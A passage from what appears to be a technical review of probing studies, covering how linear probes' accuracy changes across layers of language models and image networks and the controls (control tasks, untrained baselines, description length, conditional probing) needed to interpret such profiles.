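| Sarcasm | Sudden rise | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| HateEval | Early | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
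| CommonClaim | Early | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Counterfact | Complex | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| StrategyQA | Complex | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Coinflip | Complex | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

They also describe each profile by two points. If $\alpha_i$ is the accuracy at layer $i$ of $d$ layers, and $\beta_i = \alpha_i/\alpha_{i-1}$ is its relative change, the jumping point $J$ and the converging point $C$ are

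$$J = \min\{i/d : \beta_i \ge 1.1\}, \qquad C = \max\{i/d : |\beta_i - 1| < 0.03\}$$

$J$ marks the first layer at which accuracy grows by at least 10% over the previous layer. It misses slow rises, since a probe whose accuracy improves by 5% at each of four layers goes from 0.50 to 0.61 without a jump. $C$ should mark where accuracy levels off, but the printed formula picks the last layer with a small change, which is the last layer of the network for any curve that ends in a plateau. The reported converging points differ between models, so Jin and colleagues presumably applied a different version of the rule.

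Larger models in a family reached higher peak accuracies and tended to converge at a smaller fraction of their depth, with exceptions such as Coinflip, where larger Qwen models converged later. Comparing models by fraction of depth can mislead, because the same fraction can cover more layers in a larger model. A quarter of the way through, the probe for Counterfact scored 0.76 in the larger LLaMA-2 model, after ten layers, and 0.68 in the smaller one, after eight.

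### Does complexity explain the order?

The grouping is partly circular, because Jin and colleagues count a dataset as easy if probes do well on it in early or middle layers. The chat models' accuracy is a more independent measure of difficulty, and it doesn't fit the grouping well. CommonClaim and Sarcasm, which count as easy, were harder for the chat models than StrategyQA and Counterfact, which count as complex.

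Abstraction does not explain the order either. Jin and colleagues rank factual, emotional and inferential tasks as increasingly complex, but Counterfact is a factual dataset and its results resemble those of the reasoning datasets. Cities and Counterfact test the same concept, whether a statement is true, and both include the example "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". The false example from Cities places Lodz in the Dominican Republic, and the one from Counterfact places Kanata South Ward in Wisconsin. Rejecting the second takes more obscure knowledge, so the gap of 0.25 between the two datasets a quarter of the way through Gemma-7B's layers probably reflects how familiar the facts are.

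CommonClaim's accuracy profile is flat mostly because its classes are unequal in size. In Gemma-7B's first layer, the probe has an accuracy of 0.74 but an F1 score of only 0.05. F1 combines the share of positive examples the probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, so a score this low means that the probe labels almost every example negative. AUC is a better measure here. It is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. AUC rises from 0.61 in the first layer to 0.75 at two thirds of the depth, so CommonClaim does become easier to detect in deeper layers.

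Wording accounts for much of what remains. Probes already reach accuracies of 0.67 to 0.74 on reviews, headlines and tweets in the first layer, probably because words such as "worst" are strong clues to the label. In Cities, "Lodz" gives no clue to whether a statement is true until the network combines it with the name of a country, and the first-layer probe does no better than chance (AUC 0.44). When Jin and colleagues put a meaningless string ("aaa" or "bbb") with no connection to the labels in front of the text, accuracy in Gemma-2B converged more slowly for film reviews and sarcasm, even though the concepts were no more complex.

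Coinflip is the study's best support for the claim. The coin is still heads up if an even number of people flipped it. This is the XOR problem with one input per person, so some layers have to compute the answer. But the dataset has only 500 items, and first-layer accuracy ranges from 0.48 in LLaMA-2 13B to 0.69 in Gemma-7B, so differences of several points between layers mean little.

Bogdan's *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) used short texts, which allow a fairer comparison. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, properties of a single object (such as whether an apple is edible) were easiest to detect in layers 2–7, relations between two objects (such as a church and an organ) in layers 8–12, and analogies between four objects in layers 10–15. This order resembles the one Tenney and colleagues reported in 2019 for linguistic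 levels in BERT, an older model.

In the hardest version of the analogy test, valid and invalid analogies contain the same words, so vocabulary alone can't distinguish them. For example, "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" is valid, but "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg" is not. The difference in depth between relations and analogies is small, and Bogdan used only fifty analogies. Still, the result supports a narrower claim than Jin and colleagues make: concepts that depend on combining other results tend to become detectable later.

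### What attention brings to one position

A transformer has a second reason for rising profiles, which AlphaZero's whole-board probes do not share. Most probes on language models read the activations at one token only. Write $z_t^l$ for the activations at position $t$ after layer $l$, and $N$ for the last position. Before any layer has acted, $z_N^0$ depends only on the last token, which may be a full stop, and so

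$$I(c; z_N^0) \le I(c; x_N)$$

where $x_N$ is that token. The first attention step adds a weighted sum of vectors computed from every position up to $N$. From then on $z_N^1$ can depend on the whole text, and its Shannon information about the concept can be higher than that of $z_N^0$. This does not violate the data processing inequality, which applies to whole layers.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, show how much this matters. They had a language model write pairs of short texts with the same sentence pattern, only one of which expressed a concept such as ambition. They then fitted linear probes to Llama-3-8B, using either the last token's vector or the average across all tokens.

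For ambition, the last token's initial vector gave an accuracy close to 50%, while the average of all the initial vectors gave 87%. No layer had processed the text yet, so the 87% comes from vocabulary alone. In one pair, the ambitious speaker aims to reach a million followers and the other speaker needs the followers to see something, so words like "aim" and "reach" are clues. Accuracy at the last token rose to 81% after the first layer, 91% after layer 15 and 92% after layer 32.

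About three quarters of the last-token rise therefore occurs in a single layer, and copying may explain most of it. An attention head that weights every position equally adds a linear function of the average vector to the last token, so a probe on that token can detect much of what a probe on the average could. The last-token profile alone might suggest that the model computes the concept of ambition in its first layer, when that layer may only have copied information from earlier words to the last token. Conditional probing, which measures what a layer adds to a baseline such as the initial vectors, is one way to distinguish computation from copying.

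Averaging discards word order, so the average of Llama's initial vectors is identical for Bogdan's valid and invalid analogies about eggs and chickens, and no probe on it could tell them apart. Averaging also dilutes concepts in longer texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences, with ambition present in only two sentences of each. At layer 13, the output of the last-token probe rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell afterwards. The running average did not show this pattern because most of its tokens had nothing to do with ambition.

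Probing a different position in the text can also move a peak to a different layer. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the target phrase and probed the last filler word, the same concepts peaked in deeper layers. The filler was identical in every example, so the last word's representation could contain information about the target only after attention had moved it there. Filler before the target had almost no effect. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured how well the sentiment of film reviews could be detected in the text that a model generates after reading them. In Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy over four layers fell from 87.4% at the prompt to 75.4% at the twentieth generated token, although the review and its label had not changed.

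### Peaks before the last layer

Gemma-7B's profiles for Counterfact, StrategyQA and Coinflip all drop before the output. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern across many more tasks in *Layer by Layer*. They tested each layer's activations as text embeddings (vectors meant to summarise a text) on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. An earlier paper from the same project, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), tested Pythia 410M, LLM2Vec and Mamba 130M, which is not a transformer.

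The finding that some intermediate layer scores higher than the last one is weak evidence that intermediate layers are better. If a network had 24 equally good layers whose scores differed only by chance, an earlier layer would beat the last one in 23 out of 24 tasks on average. The size of the gains and the position of the best layers are stronger evidence. Some of the tasks also do not measure linear detectability. Clustering and re-ranking depend on distances between embeddings, which a few large, irrelevant directions can distort even though a linear probe could ignore those directions.

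Peaks before the last layer also appear in newer and larger models. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) used a multilingual version of MTEB and found that the best layer was about 70% of the way through Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used probes to predict whether a mathematical problem is solvable, in models including Qwen-30B and Gemma-31B. Most of its profiles peak in the middle to late layers and then flatten or dip slightly.

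Other profiles rise and then level off. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* detected the sentiment of a review in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with 75% accuracy at the third block and about 90% at the middle, three-quarter and final blocks. *How Much is Left?* (2026) predicted how many tokens Qwen3-4B had left to write in its answer to a maths problem. The prediction error fell mainly in the middle third of the network and then levelled off.

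The largest model with a plateau of this kind has 70 billion parameters. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used probes to predict which prompts would lead the model to give an unusual kind of response. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. Probes on a one-billion-parameter Llama model that never gave such responses reached 0.72 on the same prompts, which means that much of the signal was in the prompts themselves.

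### Why later layers can lose a concept

In a language model, the activations at a given position help to predict the next token and supply information to later positions through attention. The second use diminishes with depth because fewer attention steps remain. The attention step in layer 20 uses the output of layer 19, but no attention step follows the last layer. The last layer's output at a position affects only the prediction of the next token, so training doesn't directly push the network to preserve any other information in it.

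Training can also favour removing information that does not help predict the next token. A final matrix turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Llama-3-8B's vector has 4,096 numbers and its vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so changing the vector in almost any direction changes some of the scores. Leftover information about a concept can disturb the prediction unless a late layer cancels it, shrinks it or turns it into a form that makes the right tokens more likely. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) applied the output matrix to earlier layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa and found that the probabilities of likely next words changed sharply between the last two hidden states, which suggests that some of this conversion happens very late.

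Two contrasting results fit the explanation. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) gave instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters statements from a personality questionnaire and asked them to name the trait each one described, so the next token was the trait's name. Probe accuracy for the trait rose steeply over the first fifth of the network and stayed high to the end, though the dataset had only 60 statements.

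*Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found the opposite in Gemma 4 12B, which receives audio without a separate encoder. Accuracy for the concepts in the audio rose from 5.2% at layer 0 to 87.7% at layer 6, then fell to 36.1% at the last layer. Later positions can get the information they need from the middle layers, so there is little need for the audio positions to keep it after that. The same study shows that an early plateau can have a trivial cause. Accuracy in Qwen3-VL starts at 94.2% at layer 0 because its image encoder has already processed the images.

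Coinflip is harder to explain. Its prompt ends by asking for "Yes" or "No", so predicting the next token should require the answer, yet probe accuracy for Gemma-7B drops from 0.88 to 0.57. The model may not use the answer it has computed. The three chat models answered only 59% of these questions correctly, and when a model is about to give a wrong answer, its last layer need not contain the right one. Gemma-7B might also continue the text with something other than an answer. A cleaner test would keep the text the same, change only the question that follows it, and compare the last layers.

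In Llama-3-8B, linear probes detect the truth of a statement best in the middle layers, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether later layers lose this information or re-encode it nonlinearly. Nonlinear probes provide some evidence against re-encoding. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) used small neural networks as probes, and on its natural-language datasets these also did best at intermediate layers, such as block 14 of Llama-3.1-8B for one set of questions. In *PoolBench* (2026), concepts that linear probes could hardly detect in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B stayed near chance for nonlinear probes too, though that comparison concerns hard concepts in general rather than those that become harder to detect in later layers.

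### Falls followed by recoveries

Some profiles have more than one peak. Bogdan repeated the experiments on relations and analogies with Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. Accuracy peaked around layers 12–16, dropped, and peaked again around layers 25–33. The smaller Llama showed no double peak. As a share of total depth, the first peak comes earlier in the large model than in the small one (15–20% compared with 29–43% for relations). This matches the trend in Jin and colleagues' data, but the position of the second peak, at 31–41%, does not.

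The two peaks are clearest in what the attention and feed-forward steps add to the residual stream, so the dip between them may mean only that the layers there add little information about the relation. But the residual stream at a single token could also lose the information and later regain it, because attention can copy it again from another position.

Bogdan offers two explanations and calls both speculative. The large model may contain two hierarchies, one for phrases and a later one for the wider context, or it may return to local relations after gathering information from the rest of the text. The filler experiments fit both explanations. Buried phrases become easier to detect while detectability dips for unburied ones, and the buried phrases are easiest to detect in the residual stream around layer 35, close to the second peak.

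Smaller models can also show dips. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B the score for a reasoning concept falls below its layer-0 value between layers 6 and 14 and recovers at layer 15. This score is not an accuracy, so the result is hard to compare directly with the one for large models.

### Word identity at every depth

If deeper layers distilled meaning from text in the strong sense, they would gradually discard the exact words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce embeddings. Each test used an original text, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but changes the meaning, for example "The dog chased the cat", "The cat was pursued by the dog" and "The cat chased the dog". A layer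 passes if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its representation of the distractor.

Word overlap caused failures throughout the network, though less often in the later layers. Instruction tuning helped only from about the middle of the network onwards. The two embedding models were nearly perfect on triplets in which the distractor changed a name or another entity, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two things. Averaged vectors generally did better than last-token vectors on the entity triplets, and the difference was smaller on the others.

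These tests measure distances, so Rizwan and colleagues also fitted linear probes to predict which token stood at each position. The probes were very accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around mid-depth. Their accuracy then partly recovered before declining again near the output. Activations at earlier positions do not depend on later words, so once the network has lost a word's identity at the word's own position, later layers can only predict it from the context. Because accuracy recovered, the middle layers probably kept the identity of many words in a form that linear probes could not easily read, which is evidence against strong distillation at that depth.

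Meaning did not become easier to detect in the layers where word identity faded. On several types of MTEB task, including classification and retrieval, scores improved towards the middle layers, stalled or fell at 40–60% of the depth, and recovered near the top. The best layer was usually among the last few, though not always the last. Skean and colleagues, by contrast, often found the best layer around the middle, and so did *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* for Llama 3 and Gemma 3, two of the families that Rizwan and colleagues tested. These studies used different benchmarks and different ways of reading out each layer, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. The only consistent finding is that the last layer is often not the best.

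## Controls: how much of a rise is due to the network

A concept may become easier to detect in deeper layers because training taught the network to extract it, but the probe, the architecture, the input and the labelled data can each produce a similar rise. Researchers have devised experiments to test most of these alternatives. Several of these experiments used probes to detect a word's part of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo produces three vectors for each word, one per layer. The layer 0 vector depends only on the word's spelling, while the vectors from layers 1 and 2 come from recurrent networks that read the sentence in both directions.

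### Memorisation by the probe

A probe can predict parts of speech from a layer that represents no grammar, as long as the activations reveal which word is present. It can learn from its training examples that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner, then apply the same list to new sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure a probe's capacity for this with a control task:

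1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how often the tags occur in real text.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. "Dog" might always be a preposition.
3. Fit the same kind of probe to these labels and test it on new sentences.

The network cannot have learned the random tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity compares the two scores:

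$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the concept} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The extra capacity mainly helped the probe memorise random tags. This favours linear probes, although their 71.2% on random tags shows that they can also memorise a lot. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on real tags. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

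| Linear probe on | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained recurrent network on layer 0 | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Probe accuracy is higher on layer 1, but selectivity is higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it to predict the tag. If so, layer 1's higher accuracy does not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

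From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 points on random tags. The whole gain in selectivity therefore comes from word identity becoming harder to read, not from layer 2 representing the tags better. For a second concept, which word each word depends on grammatically, the more selective layer varied with the probe. Layer 1 was slightly more selective with a bilinear probe (6.7 against 6.2), and layer 2 was more selective with a nonlinear one (1.4 against −1.0).

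Plotting concept accuracy and control accuracy separately is more informative than plotting only their difference. If both rise with depth, easier memorisation might explain the rise in concept accuracy, but it cannot if control accuracy stays level or falls.

Control tasks work only if the same items recur in the training and test data, as words do. Chess positions rarely recur, so the random targets in the AlphaZero study could not measure memorisation. A control task for chess would need to assign random labels to something that recurs, such as the arrangement of the pawns.

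### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. If its profile also rises, training is not necessary for that part of the rise. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors at layer 0 and passed them through a random recurrent network. A linear probe on this network's output was only 0.3 points less accurate than one on ELMo's layer 2. But the probe on the untrained network was about ten points better at memorising random tags, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on layer 2 relies less on word identity and more on something ELMo learned.

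Random layers can help a probe by mixing information from neighbouring words into each position, even if haphazardly, and by supplying nonlinear functions of the input that may happen to be useful. For example, no linear probe can read the XOR of two bits from the bits themselves. Suppose a layer keeps both bits and adds one unit with arbitrary weights, $h = \text{ReLU}(0.7x_1 - 0.4x_2)$. The XOR then equals $-2.5x_1 + x_2 + 5h$ for all four inputs. Almost any random ReLU unit would work, as long as it is active for some of the inputs and inactive for others.

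In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) compared ELMo with a version whose weights above layer 0 were random. They tested seven concepts, using probes with two hidden layers. The last column below gives the random version's gain over layer 0 as a share of the trained version's gain.

| Concept | Layer 0 | Trained layer 1 | Random layer 1 | Share of the gain |
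|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 97.8% | 95.7% | 68% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 86.4% | 77.6% | 16% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9% | 94.0% | 90.3% | 72% |
| Kind of named entity | 92.3% | 95.0% | 93.5% | 44% |
| Semantic role, such as agent | 81.1% | 91.9% | 84.4% | 31% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9% | 92.9% | 90.7% | 27% |
| Semantic relation, such as instrument and user | 55.8% | 75.2% | 69.1% | 69% |

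The shares vary too much for any fixed correction for untrained features to work. They also do not show how much of the trained network's gain was learned, because a trained network may reach its score in a different way from an untrained one.

In the random version, accuracy rose at layer 1 and was nearly the same at layer 2. But in Alain and Bengio's small image classifier, which has a different architecture, the error kept falling through several random layers. An untrained baseline therefore needs a score at every layer, not just one for the whole network.

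The measured contribution of training also depends on which weights the control randomises. A control that keeps the trained word vectors isolates what the layers above them learned. Randomising all the weights also removes what the word vectors learned, so the trained network's contribution looks larger.

### The effort behind an accuracy score

Two layers can have the same probe accuracy even if the concept is much harder to learn from one of them. Voita and Titov measure this difficulty by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a layer's activations for every example, but only Alice has the labels. Their measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to reconstruct the labels.

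In the version they call online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without any compression, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ classes. Alice and Bob then fit identical probes to those labels, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

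$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(c_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ labels and $t_S$ is the size of the dataset. A label costs few bits if the probe already gives it a high probability. Voita and Titov end their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time.

Suppose a probe is trained at two layers on the same 1,000 labels for a yes-or-no concept. At one layer, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after 10 examples. At the other, the probability stays at 0.5 until the probe has seen 500 examples, then rises to 0.9. The final accuracy is the same, but encoding the labels takes about 160 bits at the first layer and 576 at the second.

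Their other version, variational coding, charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{\beta(w)}{\alpha(w)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[\sum_{i} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(c_i \mid z_i)}\right]$$

Here $w$ is the probe's weights, $\alpha$ is a distribution over them that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after fitting. The first term is the description length of the probe, which grows as $\beta$ moves away from $\alpha$. The second is the description length of the labels given the probe.

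On ELMo's layer 0, a large nonlinear probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the online code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Code length also separated the upper layers more clearly than accuracy did. Accuracy on real tags was 97.5% at layer 1 and 97.3% at layer 2, and the order changed with the random seed used to fit the probes. The code lengths were 96 kilobits at layer 1 and 115 at layer 2, and this gap persisted across five seeds.

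For parts of speech, code length is shortest at layer 1, whereas selectivity is highest at layer 2. These results are compatible because anything that makes the tags easier to learn, including word identity, shortens the code. Code length measures differences in the effort needed to learn the tags that accuracy doesn't show, but it can't separate grammar from vocabulary.

Small differences in code length also need caution. Voita and Titov report that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 for all seven concepts. This is true of their variational codes, but their online codes are slightly shorter for layer 2 than for layer 1 on named entities (26 kilobits against 27) and semantic relations (8.6 against 8.8).

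*Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes reporting accuracy and probe complexity together, because a researcher can easily optimise either one alone. A very large probe may be accurate whatever the layer represents, and the simplest possible probe ignores the activations.

### Information already in the input

Many profiles include the probe's score on the input as a baseline. Subtracting that score from every layer's score lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The subtraction can also hide information that the network has added. For example, a layer might encode the part of speech of ambiguous words, such as "can", but have lost it for all other words. Although this layer contains the part-of-speech information that the input lacks, it would score below the input because ambiguous words are fairly rare.

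In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Liang and two colleagues solve this by giving the probe the baseline as well as the layer. They fit one probe to the baseline $B$ joined to the layer's activations $z^l$, and another to $B$ joined to a vector of zeros. If the score is the negative log loss, the difference estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(z^l \to c \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid B, z^l)$$

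This is the usable information that the layer adds to the baseline. A layer no longer scores lower for dropping information that the baseline already provides.

With ELMo's layer 0 as the baseline, layer 1's advantage over layer 2 shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for broad parts of speech, and from 0.18 to 0.13 bits for grammatical relations. Layer 1 still makes slightly more information about parts of speech available than layer 2, but about half of its apparent advantage was information already in the word vectors.

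Conditional probing had a larger effect on the profile of RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer. On the ordinary measure, part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. With conditional probing, only the information already available at layer 0 declined, while the information that depends on context persisted into deeper layers. Differences between layers became smaller for grammatical relations and did not change for named entities or sentiment. A falling profile can therefore mean that a network no longer carries word identity in an easily readable form, even if it has kept what it computed from context.

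The baseline determines which information counts as new. For a probe on a text's last token, that token's own initial vector is a weak baseline, because anything copied from earlier words would count as a contribution of the layers. The average of all the text's initial vectors is a stricter baseline. A linear probe can also miss information that arises only from combining the baseline $B$ with the layer. If $B$ contains one bit and the layer contains another, the linear probe's conditional score for their XOR is zero.

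### Width, scale and probe data

Deeper layers often have more activations than early ones, and a probe with more inputs may do better for that reason alone. de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, tested this by training larger and smaller versions of networks that classified traffic signs and synthetic pictures of trains. They kept only versions whose accuracy was within 1.5 points of the original's and gave every probe the same amount of training data. The largest versions raised probe accuracy by 1.8% on average, and shrinking the train networks lowered it by 3.9%. Differences of this size could produce a small rise across layers, but probably not one of 30 points. The study compared whole networks, so it is only a rough guide to layers of different width within one network.

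They also varied the amount of training data for the probes, using eight image classifiers and five kinds of probe. For concepts relevant to the classifier's task, accuracy began to level off at about 200 examples, and with 250 it reached 97.3% of its maximum on average. Other concepts needed more examples and still scored much lower. A small dataset can therefore exaggerate a rise if the early layers need more examples than the late ones. A simple way to check for this is to refit all the probes with half the data and see whether the accuracy profile across layers keeps roughly the same shape.

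Probes with a penalty on their weights did better on average. Such probes are sensitive to scale, so it makes sense to choose the penalty separately for each layer.

When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels at random, accuracy fell by only 9.3% relative to its original value. Real labeling errors reduced accuracy more. In a dataset of bird photographs, 18.2% of the labels were wrong, nearly all because annotators had marked absent features as present, and training on those labels reduced accuracy by 13.1%. The study averages its results over layers, so it is unclear whether noise affects early and late layers equally.

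Errors in the test labels have a more predictable effect. If a share $\varepsilon$ of them is flipped at random, a true accuracy of $a$ is measured as $\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)a$. With 20% flipped, a rise from 60% to 90% is measured as a rise from 56% to 74%.

### Correlates of the concept

A probe trained to detect cars may detect roads instead. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate a probe can be if it never sees the concept during training. They fitted linear probes for 148 kinds of object to a late block of ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then fitted a second probe, using as positive examples 50 new images that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing the object. On correctly labelled test images, the original probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%, with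 chance at 50%.

The second probes reached 74% without training on any examples of the object, so a good score is weak evidence that a probe has found the concept itself. This doesn't mean that nearly all of the original probes' accuracy came from correlates. The second probes were trained on images that the original probes had selected, and some of those images may share real features with the object, as a donkey does with a horse.

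Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to supplement accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced at random. For standard probes it was 55.1%, compared with 82.9% on normal images. Probes trained to match the object's outline did worse on normal images (63.3%) but better on altered ones (59.0%).
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline. It was 0.16 for standard probes and 0.23 for those trained on outlines.
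- Augmentation robustness measures how little the activations move along the probe's direction when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or changes the background.

The fall in hard accuracy suggests that the probes relied heavily on backgrounds, but the network may also process objects on random backgrounds less well because they look unnatural. The robustness scores were all above 0.9, but high scores are less informative in a space with thousands of dimensions, where almost any direction is nearly at right angles to a given change.

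Probes at different depths may rely on different correlates of a concept, which could make a layer profile misleading. The snake probes in ResNet-18 are a possible example, since they seemed to use textures in an early layer and whole snakes later. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that probes on later layers can be more accurate yet match the concept less well, but they did not measure hard accuracy layer by layer and call for further work.

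The choice of labelled images can also change which concept a neuron appears to detect. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) used two image collections to find the concept that best matched each of 123 neurons. For 69 of them, the two collections gave very different concepts. Only seven of those 69 neurons responded strongly to both concepts, so neurons that detect several concepts do not explain most of the disagreement.

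### Properties the task cannot use

Even if a probe finds exactly the intended concept, the network may not need it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained another set on the same number of ordinary pairs, then fitted small nonlinear probes to both sets to predict the tense of new sentences.

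In one type of network, probes for tense scored 82.8% when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had ordinary training. Chance was 50%. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the comparison with singular subjects and singular objects. Across four types of network and all three properties, scores under the two kinds of training never differed by more than 2.7 points. The probes' training and test sentences used different words for the property in question, so memorising words cannot explain the result.

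Most of the information about tense came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the vectors instead started from random values, probe accuracy in the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Networks whose vectors started from random values still encoded properties that their task did not require.

The past-tense experiment is a better test of relevance than of whether networks discard irrelevant information, because a network that sees only the past tense has no variation in tense to remove. In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues added a property to artificial data as random noise, so that it varied but had no connection with the correct answer. Probes could still predict the property considerably better than chance. The strong version of distillation would require the networks to discard everything irrelevant, and they did not.

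De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues did find clearly higher accuracy for concepts relevant to the task, including in three networks that learned to recognise different types of train, all probed for the same 11 concepts. Training may make relevant concepts easier to detect on average, but a high score for one concept is not enough to show that the task needs it.

### What a credible profile needs

A researcher can test most of the alternative explanations by adding further curves to the same plot.

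| Alternative explanation | What to add at every layer | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorises | The same probe on a control task | Control accuracy does not rise with accuracy on the concept |
| The architecture is enough | Several untrained copies of the network | The trained profile rises clearly more |
| The input already provides the concept | A conditional score with the input as the baseline | The conditional score also rises |
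| Width, scale or sample size favours deep layers | Rescaled activations, an equal number of inputs per probe and smaller training sets | The rise remains |
| The probe uses a correlate | Test examples without the usual correlates | The rise remains |
| The differences are random | Several seeds and data splits | The rise is larger than the variation between repeats |

Few studies need every row of the table. For a concept that a program can calculate exactly, such as a legal capture in chess, correlates are a bigger concern than label errors. For a transformer probed at its last token, comparisons with the untrained network and with averaged word vectors are the most useful checks for copying.

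*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) combines two of these controls in the language model Pythia-410M. It compares real part-of-speech probes with control probes at layers 5, 13 and 21, then repeats the comparison with a quarter, a sixteenth and a sixty-fourth of the labelled data. The random control labels are the same for every sample size, so differences between sample sizes cannot come from chance differences in those labels.

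## Rules for reading a location from a profile

Papers often reduce a layer profile to a single layer and treat that layer as the place where the network forms the concept. Even if the profile has passed every control for memorisation, copying and width, the layer they report still depends on the rule used to pick it.

### Four rules applied to one profile

Suppose that a residual network has nine layers, and that linear probes for a yes-or-no concept reach the following (invented) accuracies.

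| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 52 | 53 | 55 | 71 | 88 | 93 | 94 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| Gain over previous layer | – | 1 | 2 | 16 | 17 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Four common rules give four different locations.

| Rule | Location | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | Layer 8 | A concept is located where a probe reads it best |
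| First layer within two points of the highest | Layer 6 | Small differences near the top are unimportant |
| Steepest rise | Layer 5 | The layer that adds the most accuracy does the most work |
| Average depth, weighted by gain | 4.6 | One average can describe how the gains are spread |

For the last rule, each layer's number counts in proportion to its gain. With layer 1 as the starting point, this gives

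$$\frac{2(1)+3(2)+4(16)+5(17)+6(5)+7(1)+8(0.5)+9(-0.2)}{94.3-52} = \frac{196.2}{42.3} \approx 4.6$$

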